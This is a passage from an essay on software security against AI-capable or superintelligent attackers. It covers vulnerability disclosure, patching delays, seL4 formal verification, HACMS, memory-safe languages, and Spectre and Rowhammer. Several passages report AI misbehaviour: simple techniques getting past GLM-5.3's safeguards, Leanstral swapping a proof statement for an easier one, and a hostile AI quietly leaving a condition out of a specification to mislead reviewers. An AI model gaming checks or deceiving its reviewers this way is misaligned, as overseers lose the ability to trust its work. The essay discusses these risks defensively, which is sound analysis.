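His experience may not contradict Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. That figure covers only findings the outside firms have checked, and it includes flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers see no need to fix. One project is also a small sample. Still, if most of a maintainer's unreviewed reports are wrong, dealing with them takes time away from fixing real flaws.

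Maintainers were already short of time. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says security reports to curl doubled in a year. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so they could design fixes.

Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably reflects the quick repairs, because the programme was less than seven weeks old and maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. It leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch, so it will rise as they are fixed. By November some serious flaws had been waiting for more than 90 days.

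Organisations repair their own code much faster. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a weaker model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. They could decide what to change without having to persuade a volunteer.

### Shorter deadlines

Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it to the maintainers and gives them a fixed period, customarily 90 days, to repair it before publishing the details. The threat of publication discourages maintainers from ignoring the report, but publishing an unrepaired flaw also helps attackers.

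From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit remains seven days. Maintainers who have already missed the 90-day deadline for a serious flaw get another 30 days before Anthropic publishes it.

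Anthropic's two reasons are that models can now help write fixes and that a bug one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another, so a flaw may not stay secret for 90 days. It says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no rate. Rediscovery helps the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but only because their defender fixes each flaw immediately. When repairs take months, attackers will probably find the same flaws before they are fixed, so rediscovery hurts defenders during the transition, although it should help them in the long run, once repairs are fast.

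Shorter deadlines can make maintainers hurry but don't increase the number of maintainers. If they still fix about 100 flaws a month, more flaws will become public before they are fixed. Anthropic hopes to avoid this by agreeing on a sustainable pace with each project before sending many reports, and by including a suggested patch where possible.

### From a fix to a safe machine

After maintainers release a fix, people still have to install it, and Anthropic's dashboard doesn't measure this stage. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that forged the certificates websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have used it to set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate to the victim.

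wolfSSL's developers had fixed the flaw by late May, but this didn't immediately protect all the devices. A manufacturer that builds wolfSSL into a product has to add the corrected version to its own software, test it and release an update. Then the owners have to install it. A worldwide repair of this kind depends on thousands of separate decisions, and some owners won't know that their device contains wolfSSL at all.

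The hospital in the invented attack would have further reasons to wait. Its technicians would need to check that the update doesn't stop the scanners from sending images to the patient records, and a ward would have to agree to do without a machine while it restarts. This caution is sensible because a bad update can do as much harm as an attack. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted airlines.

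Some equipment can't be updated at all. The manufacturer of a scanner, for example, may have closed, or may support the machine only with its old software. Anthropic accepts that flaws in critical infrastructure and in published technical standards can't always be fixed within its new deadlines. When a standard is flawed, every product that follows it may have to change.

Owners can still put old equipment behind a newer device that blocks unwanted connections, or disconnect it from the network. This works well against ordinary criminals. Against a superintelligent attacker, the newer device would have to be nearly free of flaws, though disconnected equipment would be much harder to reach.

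When software makers fix flaws faster, they also create more work for the hospital. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expects its releases to keep growing for some time. If the hospital can test only as many updates as before, it will fall further behind.

### How many flaws are open at once

The total number of flaws in a program matters less to the hospital than how many an attacker could use today. This *standing exposure* is the rate at which usable flaws appear multiplied by how long each one lasts:

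flaws open at once = new flaws per year × lifetime in years

If 20 exploitable flaws appear each year and each lasts 30 days, an average of about 1.6 are open at any moment (20 × 30/365). If each lasts one day, the average falls to about 0.05. The last column of the table assumes that flaws appear at random times.

| Lifetime of each flaw | Open on average | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
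| 243 days | 13.3 | Nearly 100% |
| 30 days | 1.6 | 81% |
| 7 days | 0.4 | 32% |
| 1 day | 0.05 | 5% |

The first row uses Healey's figure for the average time organisations take to patch. At that speed, even a tenfold cut in new flaws would leave 1.3 open on average, so defenders need to patch faster as well as reduce the number of new flaws.

Fast repair is particularly useful against an attacker who must disable many organisations at once. Suppose an attacker needs ten organisations to be vulnerable on the same day, and flaws appear independently in each. If each flaw lasts 30 days, the chance is about 12%. If each lasts one day, it is practically zero. These odds don't apply if all ten use the same software, because they then become vulnerable together.

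Faster patching is less useful against an attacker who needs only one way in and can wait. Even if each vulnerability lasts only one day, the hospital is still vulnerable for about 20 days a year, and a patch doesn't remove an intruder who got in on one of those days. Anthropic (2026) says that state-backed attackers have already spent years gaining footholds in critical systems.

The calculation also depends on when a flaw's lifetime begins. The patch gap starts when somebody discovers the flaw, which is reasonable if attackers and defenders discover flaws at about the same time. But a superintelligent attacker might find a flaw on the day the software is released. The flaw's lifetime would then include all the years before defenders noticed it, as with the 15-year-old flaw in Firefox. If 20 such flaws appeared each year and each lasted 15 years, 300 would be open at once, and cutting the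 installation time from 243 days to one would barely change that number. Against this attacker, the developer's search for flaws before release matters far more than quick patching.

### How many flaws attackers use

VulnCheck tracked 442 of the flaws that Anthropic has found and knew of only two (0.45%) that attackers had so far exploited. One was in the publishing platform Ghost and let anybody read a site's database without logging in.

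This gives an ordinary organisation good reason not to panic about every flaw on the list. Criminals need only a few reliable methods, and many flaws are hard to use or give them little of value. The figure covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and it leaves out the thousands of findings that aren't public yet.

Attackers ignore most flaws partly because exploits are expensive to write, so their current behaviour is a poor guide to what a more capable attacker would do. The Atlantic Council cites a report by Anthropic's security team that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed Firefox and Windows flaws into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. At that price, an attacker could try to exploit all 442 flaws for less than $900,000. Many attempts would fail, but a wealthy attacker wouldn't have to guess which flaws were worth trying.

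### Organisations that fall behind

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that secure software at the best companies won't protect everyone else. Many firms depend on old software, have few security staff and install fixes slowly. This can be a rational way to save money if attackers prefer richer targets. But when AI makes each additional attack cheaper, firms that were previously ignored become worth attacking. And because attacks now follow the disclosure of a vulnerability so quickly, a slow firm that improves until it patches as fast as the best firms do today may still be too slow.

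Some of these organisations are essential. Anthropic writes that the people who defend critical infrastructure and open-source software are severely short of resources. A breach at a small shop may do only local damage, but a water company with two overworked technicians could be a weak point in a country's defences.

An optimist could reply that weak organisations don't need to become good at security if somebody else does the work. Automatic updates can install a fix overnight without the user deciding anything. A clinic that rents its email and records system from a large provider gets that provider's fixes without employing a security expert. AI could write a patch, test it on a copy of the clinic's network and install it, which would remove most human delays.

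I think this reply is right about ordinary office software, where updates already work this way for many people. It is weaker for scanners and power stations, where a failed update can hurt somebody. An operator can reduce that risk by testing an update on a few machines first, but the others stay exposed during the test. Automatic updates also increase the dependence on shared suppliers that worries Lohn.

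AI-written patches haven't yet removed the backlog either. Anthropic sends suggested fixes with its reports where it can, but only 12% of the reported flaws have a known fix. Maintainers still have to understand a patch before they accept it, because a wrong one can break the program or add a new flaw. Defenders could fix flaws much faster if they let AI approve its own patches, but then the security of the whole system would depend on that AI being honest as well as competent.

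Money would help with some of the ordinary delays. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them, and getting the repaired software installed. Judging by the company's own figures, that is the right place for the effort.

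### A head start of about five months

Restricted access gives defenders time only until attackers have a similar model. On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) argued that attackers already had one. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, which comes from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

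Anthropic's access controls seem to work on its own models. In a test of multistage hacking tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked all 50 attempts by a user without special access. Users with permission for authorised attacks met no blocks and completed 34 of 50. But Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI, so independent tests deserve more weight. The American government's AI testing centre has also published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability.

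Five months is shorter than the 243 days that organisations take to install an average patch. Even if Mythos found a flaw on its first day and the maintainer fixed it immediately, many machines could still have been vulnerable when GLM-5.3 arrived. Anthropic said in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

The head start was still useful. Partners such as Cloudflare could repair systems that they ran themselves without waiting for millions of users. A model of similar ability would probably have found the flaws they removed. The feared wave of attacks hadn't appeared by early October. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the first month or so after its release. That is mildly reassuring, but a month is a short time, and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker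 ran on a private computer.

A longer head start would require AI companies to restrict their best models for longer, or competitors to catch up more slowly. It would help only against attackers who have to wait for the technology. If the attacker is the most capable AI itself, giving defenders early access to it means asking it to find the flaws it could later use against them.

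## The seL4 kernel and software with a proof

Mozilla and Glasswing's partners find flaws one at a time, and they can't tell how many are left. Formal verification avoids this problem because a machine-checked proof covers every input a program could receive, including inputs that only a superintelligence would think to try. For decades it was too expensive for all but very small programs. The best known of these is seL4, the core of an operating system, which a team at the Australian research centre NICTA finished proving correct in 2009.

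### What a proof adds to testing

Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues (2009) give, in their project paper *seL4*, an example of a bug that testing can miss. A program takes two whole numbers, x and y. If x is less than y, it divides x by y, and otherwise it divides y by x. A tester who tries x = 4, y = 2 and then x = 8, y = 16 runs every line and sees nothing wrong. But if x = −1 and y = 0, the program divides by zero.

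To prove the program safe, somebody must first write down what "safe" means. A specification might be:

*For every x and y, the program never divides by zero, and the result is never too large to store.*

When x is less than y, the proof has to show that y isn't zero. That doesn't follow, so the proof fails, and the point where it fails reveals the bug. Suppose the programmer adds a check for zero. The proof now fails on a case that Klein and colleagues don't mention. A computer that stores whole numbers in 32 bits can hold −2,147,483,648 but not +2,147,483,648, so dividing the first by −1 gives a result too large by one to store. Once the programmer adds a check for this case too, the proof succeeds for all 18 quintillion pairs of numbers at once.

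The gateway in the invented hospital attack had the same sort of bug. A username longer than 256 characters would overwrite adjacent memory, so the programmer could not have proved that no username ever does.

### From the specification to the machine code

An operating system's *kernel* is the part that runs with full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can cause any amount of damage. seL4 is a *microkernel*, so its designers moved everything they could out of the kernel and into ordinary programs. This left about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, the language closest to machine code. The kernel shares out memory and processor time, passes messages between programs, and stops them from interfering with each other.

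The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows how they differ. In the *abstract specification*, which covers what the kernel does but not how, the scheduler's rule amounts to this:

*Switch to any program that is ready to run, or switch to the idle program.*

The *executable specification* adds a scheduling method in which each priority level has a queue and programs of equal priority take turns. The C code implements this efficiently with arrays and pointers.

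The proof shows that each level *refines* the one above it, meaning it never does anything the higher level doesn't allow. The proof starts with a state of the C program and a matching state of the specification. For each action the kernel can take, it shows that the specification allows an action after which the two states match again. If every step preserves the match, the states keep matching for as long as the kernel runs.

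The proof assumes almost nothing about the programs running on top of the kernel. They may make any request and change any memory they can access, in any way. The proof therefore covers everything a superintelligent program could do, unless the program can break one of the proof's assumptions.

In later work, automatic tools check that the machine code for some processors does what the C code does, so users don't have to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that in a correctly configured system, no program can read or change another's data without permission. The seL4 project also lists versions it hasn't verified, including the one for several processor cores.

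### What the proof takes for granted

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the proof to hold:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly are correct (the figure is for ARM processors).
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state.
- The hardware works as described, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.

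The proof of confidentiality also does not cover leaks through timing. Attacks such as Spectre and Rowhammer exploit these gaps between real hardware and the proof's description of it.

The seL4 project considers its list of assumptions an advantage, because reviewers can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of thousands of lines of code. This is true, but attackers can read the list too, and Klein and colleagues say that anyone who wants to break seL4 should start there.

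The seL4 project says that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a case where verified code departs from its specification. It has found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about hardware. These are the project's own claims, but the code and proofs are public, so a counterexample would be hard to hide.

### The cost in person-years

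Designing and writing seL4 took about two and a half person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. Roughly nine of those 20 went into tools that other projects can reuse. The team expected that a second kernel of the same kind would take eight person-years, including the proof, about twice the estimate for one without a proof.

The proof was 200,000 lines long. While checking the C code against the executable specification, the team found 160 bugs. Testing and other ordinary methods had caught only 16 of them. Many of the rest could crash the kernel or create a vulnerability.

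Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, compared seL4 with other verified software. Their figures for seL4 leave out the general tools and include later proofs:

| System | What it is | Lines of code and proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Microkernel | 10,000 of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 |
| CompCert | Compiler for C | 42,000 together | 3 |
| FSCQ | File system | 24,000 together | Under 5 |
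| CertiKOS | Hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 |
| Quark | Web browser | 5,500 together | 0.5 |

Apart from seL4 and CompCert, these were research prototypes, and Quark was far from a full browser. Fisher and colleagues think CompCert took less work than seL4 partly because a compiler's job is easy to state. The program it produces must mean the same as the one it was given. A compiler also works in separate stages, which researchers can prove correct one at a time, whereas almost every part of a microkernel depends on the others.

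The seL4 proof took 11 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. If effort grew in proportion to code size, proving a million lines would take about 1,260 person-years. The actual effort would probably be greater, because larger programs have more interactions between their parts.

Changing the kernel can also mean a lot of work on the proof. The team needed less than a week to update the proof after adding one simple request that programs could make of the kernel. But another change, which affected less than 5% of the code, broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on, and the repair took about a person-year. Firefox has a new main release every few weeks, and no browser maker could keep a proof up to date at that pace with the methods of 2009.

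### An attack on a flying helicopter

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to test whether a proven kernel could protect a much larger system. The test vehicles were a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that flies itself but can carry two pilots. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers were confident that nobody could hack the helicopter. In 2013 a red team of professional attackers hired by DARPA got far enough into its computers to crash it or send it wherever they liked.

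The rebuilding concentrated on the mission computer, which handles communications and the camera. As *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes it, Boeing's engineers did most of the work, in these steps:

1. They put the existing software, which ran on Linux, inside a virtual machine on top of seL4. This didn't make it any safer by itself.
2. They split the software into separate compartments, with only the necessary connections between them.
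3. They rewrote the most important parts, such as the code that checks commands from the ground, as small programs that needed no Linux.
4. They left the camera software on Linux and assumed that an attacker would take it over.

The red team then had six weeks with all the source code and design documents, but failed to break in remotely. They were next given root access to the compartment with the camera software, as if they had already broken into the weakest part. They could wreck the camera software but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. seL4 enforced the compartment's boundary, whereas one more flaw was enough to escape from the sandbox in the invented hospital attack.

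In February 2017 the helicopter flew over Arizona with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a maintenance worker's USB stick attacked it. The malware took over some subsystems but did not affect the flight. DARPA also says hackers failed to break into the quadcopter at DEF CON, a hacking conference.

The attackers' failure is impressive because they started with more access than real attackers usually have. But the HACMS threat model excluded physical attacks and radio jamming, and it assumed the hardware was correct. The attackers were also humans with only six weeks, so their failure is only modest evidence about what a superintelligence could do in years.

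The proof is stronger evidence, but it covered less than the reports may suggest. DARPA writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their compartment, but *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the link between the kernel's proof and the security of the whole helicopter remained informal. Most of the rewritten code had much weaker proofs than seL4. The helicopter was also supposed to obey any properly authenticated command, so someone who stole the ground station's keys could have flown it.

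*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) presents an attack model as a threat to the HACMS approach and discusses security flaws in MAVLink, a protocol that drones use to exchange messages. A kernel that isolates programs from each other can still deliver a harmful message that the protocol allows.

### Safer languages for everyone else

The engineers wrote much of the new code for HACMS in Ivory, a *memory-safe language*. Unlike C, such a language prevents a program from using memory it shouldn't, usually by rejecting dangerous code during compilation or by stopping the program when it tries something forbidden. If the hospital's gateway had been written in a memory-safe language, an overlong username might have crashed it, but the attacker could not have used the extra characters to take control.

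Memory-safe languages give a far weaker guarantee than seL4's, but it needs no specialists and applies to any amount of code. These languages are designed to prevent use-after-free errors, which made up more than half of the flaws in Firefox's late-October release.

Google has tried this on a large scale by writing much of Android's new code in Rust. In November 2025 it reported that memory errors had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, from 76% in 2019. It estimated about 0.2 such flaws per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of its C and C++. The Rust estimate comes from a single flaw in about five million lines, all of it fairly new, so it could easily be several times too high or too low, but the rate would still be far below that of C and C++. Rust lets programmers mark sections of code as "unsafe", where the compiler doesn't enforce all its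 rules.

Other automatic tools offer limited guarantees with as little effort. Fisher and colleagues describe Infer, which Facebook runs on every change to its apps. Each run takes less than ten minutes and checks for only two kinds of error.

Even without memory errors, an attacker can exploit logic errors, which no language can rule out in general. For society's most important systems, defenders probably need both safe languages for most of the code and full proofs for the small parts that everything else relies on.

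### Buterin's secure core

This is close to what Buterin (2026) proposed in *A shallow dive into formal verification*. He accepts that AI will produce a lot of hasty code and that bugs will multiply, but he expects software to split into a small secure core and insecure edges. The edges would run in sandboxes, with only the permissions they need. The core would control everything important, so he thinks engineers should keep it small and use AI to make it more secure rather than to add features. The future cores he names are parts of the operating system's kernel, Ethereum, some hardware and the systems behind connected devices.

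The Little Bird already worked roughly like this, with the camera software as an edge. Buterin more recently suggested that an AI could write the code inside the core directly in assembly, which runs fast but is very hard to read. A second version, in a readable language, would show people what the program is supposed to do, and a proof would show that the two versions always behave the same way. People would then need to understand only the readable version, which would partly answer Mozilla's worry about AI-written code.

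Buterin thinks formal verification works best when a goal is much simpler than the program that achieves it. His example is a STARK, a cryptographic method for convincing others that a computer ran a program correctly. The software is very complex, but its main property can be stated briefly: if the check succeeds, running program P on input x gives y, unless someone has broken the hash function.

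Buterin's later advice to verify whole programs is compatible with leaving code outside the core unproven, but only if that code is reliably isolated. Inside the core, a flaw in one unverified part can break the guarantees proved for all the others.

### What AI has done to the cost

*Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs* (Hirai, April 2026) described verification as cheaper than ever. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and AI models have become good at writing them. The models can work for hours without supervision, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow.

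zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* gives an idea of the pace. A developer sits in a Portuguese café while AI agents send him new Lean proofs, which he approves on his phone. He reports 200 to 600 *commits*, or recorded changes to the code, per day. This is a measure of activity, and he counted it himself. An agent can make hundreds of tiny changes without proving anything difficult.

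Buterin runs a small model called Leanstral on his laptop at about 15 tokens (short pieces of words) per second. If a line of proof takes about 15 tokens, the model could write out a proof as long as seL4's in under three days. But the people who proved seL4 spent most of their effort on finding out which properties the kernel always preserves and redesigning the code when a proof failed, rather than on typing. How much AI helps with such proofs therefore depends mainly on how much of the work of finding properties and redesigning code it can take over.

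Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* says that for most software, a proof of correctness still costs more than accepting uncertainty about whether the software is correct. Nethermind sells machine-checked proofs, so it has no obvious reason to understate their value.

None of this shows how much the cost of a proof like seL4's has fallen. A good test would be to have AI prove a new kernel of similar size correct, without the proof being in the AI's training data, and to record the computing costs and every hour of human help. If AI cut the human effort a hundredfold, the 1,260 person-years for a million lines would fall to about 13, which a browser company could pay for but a volunteer maintainer could not.

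### Proving the wrong thing

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help if the specification leaves out something important. *The Proof*, a page by the seL4 researchers at Trustworthy Systems, warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* distinguishes the gap between a program and its specification, which a proof closes, from the gap between the specification and the world, which it leaves open.

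seL4's scheduler shows how easily the second gap can appear. The abstract rule lets the kernel switch to any program that is ready to run, or to the idle program. A kernel that always chose the idle program would satisfy this rule perfectly and never do any work. The real kernel avoids this only because the more detailed specification also says how to choose. An omission like this would be obvious on the first day of use. An omission that matters only when someone attacks the system might go unnoticed for years.

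Cryptography has an older example, which Buterin takes from the critics Koblitz and Menezes. In 1979 Michael Rabin invented an encryption scheme with a proof that anyone who could decrypt messages could also factor a very large number, a task experts believed to be practically impossible. Ronald Rivest then pointed out that an attacker who tricked the owner into decrypting chosen messages could use the replies to factor the number and break the scheme completely. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the attacker could not get the owner to decrypt such messages.

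Buterin proposes expressing the same intention in several ways and checking that they agree. A team might write a slow, simple version of a program and prove that the fast one matches it, then ask ten people to list properties the program should have and prove those too. This would catch many honest mistakes but not one that everybody makes, and Buterin admits that even ten equivalent programs could share the same fatal flaw.

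But some specifications are much safer than others. "No program can change another program's memory without permission" is short, and it rules out a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of. "Only legitimate staff can read a patient's record" requires a definition of legitimate staff that still works when an attacker has stolen a nurse's password. How much a proof helps against a superintelligent attacker depends on having properties of the first kind to prove.

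### Flaws around the edges

Even with a good specification, most systems contain unverified parts. John Regehr and colleagues tested C compilers on random programs and reported 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, which has a proof. According to Fisher and colleagues, the CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in the proof's description of the hardware. In one case, CompCert produced an instruction with a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the description set no limit. Regehr's team used about six years of processor time to test the verified part and found no case of wrong code, but they found such bugs in every other compiler they tested.

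Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs, mostly where verified code met unverified code. None of the bugs were in the protocols the developers had proved correct, but some crashed servers or returned wrong results.

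These problems still occur. In November 2025 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux, a partly verified library, could create different keys and signatures from the same input on different computers. The error was in code for certain ARM chips, and nobody had finished the proof for that code.

These results are encouraging for ordinary security, because the proofs worked and testers now know where to look for flaws. In seL4, the unverified start-up and assembly code comes to fewer than 2,000 lines, which people can inspect very thoroughly. A superintelligent attacker is a harder case, because it may need only one flaw in those lines or in the hardware. Still, a flaw in 2,000 carefully reviewed lines is much harder to find than one among the millions in an ordinary operating system, and the reviewed lines may contain none.

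### Fooling the checker or its readers

An attacker might also try to get a false proof accepted, as Ruthenis warned in his comment on Kokotajlo's repost. He was imagining a superintelligence that gives people a tool as part of a deal, along with a proof that the tool is safe.

The usual reply is that a checker can be very simple. Finding a proof may take enormous ingenuity, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from the rules. Klein and colleagues say that someone could write an independent checker for seL4's proof in a few hundred lines. CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) makes the general case for proof assistants, on the grounds that other security tools often contain long, complicated code that may itself be wrong.

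Different teams can write several checkers in different languages and run them on separate machines, so that a false proof would have to pass all of them. This is a good defence, but it doesn't yet cover every step. Some of the tools that compare seL4's C code with its machine code, such as Z3, offer less assurance than the main proof checker.

AI can also cheat without finding a bug. Buterin reports that Leanstral once replaced the statement it was supposed to prove with an easier one. The checker would accept such a proof, since the easier statement may well be true. Developers can prevent this by storing the original statement where the AI can't edit it and comparing it with the statement the AI proved before they accept the proof.

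Misleading human readers is the more serious threat. If a specification runs to a thousand lines, a superintelligence that helped write it could leave out one condition without anyone noticing. Developers can look for such gaps by breaking the program on purpose, for example by removing a password check. If the altered program still satisfies the specification, the specification is missing something. But developers can only try the kinds of damage they think of.

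This danger is greatest when the hostile AI writes the software. If people write the specification and a weaker, trusted AI finds the proof, an outside attacker can't plant anything in either and has to find a mistake that the defenders made by accident. The proof's main limitation is then that people have to keep the attacker out of the team that builds the software, as they do with all software.

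### What society could rebuild

The best candidates for verification are small programs that many others depend on. Fisher and colleagues list kernels, hypervisors, compilers, file systems, sandboxes and cryptography. By 2017, researchers had verified at least a limited version of each. DARPA has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and Collins Aerospace (2025) has completed a first integration of seL4 into its aircraft mission software.

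Machines that must never do certain things are also good candidates for proof. The Little Bird had a small proven program that overrode everything else if the helicopter was about to leave its permitted area. Similarly, a small proven limiter could stop a hospital's drug pump from exceeding a maximum dose, even if an attacker controlled the rest of its software. Proving the limiter correct is easier than proving the whole pump correct, but the limiter works only if the sensors are accurate and a doctor has set the right maximum.

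Existing code is much harder to prove correct. Fisher and colleagues advise against trying, because it is easier to write code and its proof together. So a hospital can't order a proof for its current Windows servers. If an old scanner's manufacturer still exists and thinks the work is worth paying for, it could put the scanner's software in a compartment, as Boeing did with the camera.

Some software can't be specified exactly, however much anyone spends. Nobody can write down exactly what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image, or which emails a hospital clerk should trust. Patient records pose a related problem, because a doctor in an emergency may need to open the file of someone they have never treated, and an impostor could exploit a rule flexible enough to allow this.

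Isolation is also less useful when the valuable data is inside the vulnerable compartment. The helicopter could fly without its camera, but a hospital can't treat patients properly without their records. An intruder who controls the records program can steal or encrypt the records without escaping the program's sandbox. A small, proven backup program that never deletes old copies would let the hospital restore its records, though it could not undo the theft.

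## Spectre, Rowhammer and attacks beneath the software

The proof of seL4 assumes that the hardware works as described, and its proof of confidentiality leaves out timing. Two attacks show why those exceptions matter. Spectre, published in January 2018, lets a program read another program's secrets by measuring how long operations take. Rowhammer, described in 2014, lets a program change data that it has no permission to write. Neither needs a mistake in the victim's code, so even finding every bug in that code would not have prevented them.

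### How Spectre leaks a secret

A processor works much faster than the main memory it reads from, so it could lose several hundred clock cycles waiting for a value that determines its next step. Most modern processors instead guess which way the program will go and carry on, a technique called *speculative execution*. This saves time when the guess is right. After a wrong guess, the processor discards the results and returns to its saved state, which designers assumed made the mistake harmless.

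Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) showed in *Spectre Attacks* that when the processor undoes a wrong guess, the data it loaded during that guess stays in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Cached data arrives sooner, so a program can find out what is there by timing its own reads. This is a *side channel*, a leak of information through a computer's physical behaviour, such as its timing or power use, rather than through its intended output.

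Suppose a program holds a list of 100 public entries, and a password comes after them in memory. Before it looks up an entry, the program checks that the requested number is no higher than 100. After many valid requests, the processor starts to predict that the check will succeed. When someone asks for entry 150, the processor reads a letter of the password before the check finishes and uses that letter to choose what to load next. When the check fails, the processor discards the result and the program refuses the request. But the loaded data is still in the cache, and an attacker who works out which data was loaded can infer the letter.

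Every line of this program is correct. An ordinary proof of correctness would succeed because it covers the values the program computes, not how long it takes to compute them. Sandboxes, the separation between programs and the guarantees of safe languages all rely on the processor to carry out their checks faithfully, so Spectre weakened all of them at once. Kocher and colleagues showed that the attack, which can reveal data but not alter it, works on Intel, AMD and ARM processors, and even from JavaScript, the language web pages use.

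### How Rowhammer changes data

Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the computer regularly refreshes every cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and each time the computer opens a row to read it, the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. If a program opens one row often enough between refreshes, some bits in those neighbouring rows flip from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1.

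The attacker's program reads only its own memory, as it is allowed to. But the next row may contain a *page table*, the operating system's record of which program can use which memory. As *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) explains, flipping bits in that table can give the program powers it shouldn't have. A proof that the kernel never writes a wrong entry in its page table doesn't rule out this attack, because Rowhammer changes the entry without the kernel writing to it.

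The 2014 study found Rowhammer in 110 of 129 memory modules, according to *RowHammer* (2016). Manufacturers had known about it since at least 2012 but considered it a reliability fault. Onur Mutlu, whose group did the study, recalls that one conference rejected the paper in 2013 and that two of six reviewers at the next conference also wanted to reject it. According to Mutlu's *Retrospective* (2023), Google researchers used Rowhammer to take control of a kernel in 2015.

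### Spectre after eight years of fixes

Kocher and colleagues warned that any fix in software or microcode (the updatable instructions inside a processor) would be a stop-gap. A compiler could insert an instruction at every branch to stop the guessing, but this would slow programs severely. The industry mostly chose narrower protections that slowed programs less. Even so, according to TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns targeting JIT engines*, the early fixes slowed many chips significantly and left some computers unusable.

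Researchers have kept finding ways around these protections:

- **October 2024.** Wikner (2024), in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, reported that a command meant to erase the processor's stored predictions left some of them in place on certain Intel chips, because the microcode had a bug.
- **June 2025.** *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) described an attack that crosses the boundaries between privilege levels with every Spectre protection switched on.
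- **August 2026.** Two researchers at MIT exploited the short interval between the moment when the computer makes its predictions safe and the moment when it uses them. AMD issued a fix and Intel paid them a reward, according to Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*.
- **September 2026.** VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) showed that predictions can outlive the code they were made for. The attack affects programs that generate machine code as they run, which includes browsers and the Linux kernel. Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR* reports that every processor the team tested was affected, whether from Intel, AMD or Arm.

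Some of these attacks are slow. The rate for MIT's attack comes from SC Media's *Researchers bypass Spectre v2 mitigations*, the rate for Branch Target Reuse from TechRadar, and the rate for a chip using the newer RISC-V design from SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026). The values in the last column were calculated by division.

| Attack | Processor | Bytes per second | Time to read 16 gigabytes |
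|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's attack | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 | 93 years |
| Spectre on RISC-V | T-Head Xuantie C910 | 338 | 18 months |
| Branch Target Reuse | Intel Raptor Cove | About 5,700 | About a month |

At these rates an attacker can't copy a hospital's records but can steal passwords and encryption keys, which are small. The MIT researchers read Linux's password file in 18 minutes. The intruder in the invented hospital attack needed one administrator's password and could then use the network's ordinary connections.

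### Rowhammer on newer memory

Computer makers first responded to Rowhammer by refreshing memory more often, which slowed computers and used more energy. Memory makers then added circuits that detect rows opened unusually often and refresh their neighbours, and they advertised the new chips as free of Rowhammer. In 2020 Mutlu and his colleagues got past these circuits by using many rows at once. Meanwhile, memory cells had shrunk, so bits flipped more easily. By 2023, about 10,000 openings could be enough to flip a bit, which Mutlu says is orders of magnitude fewer than when his group began.

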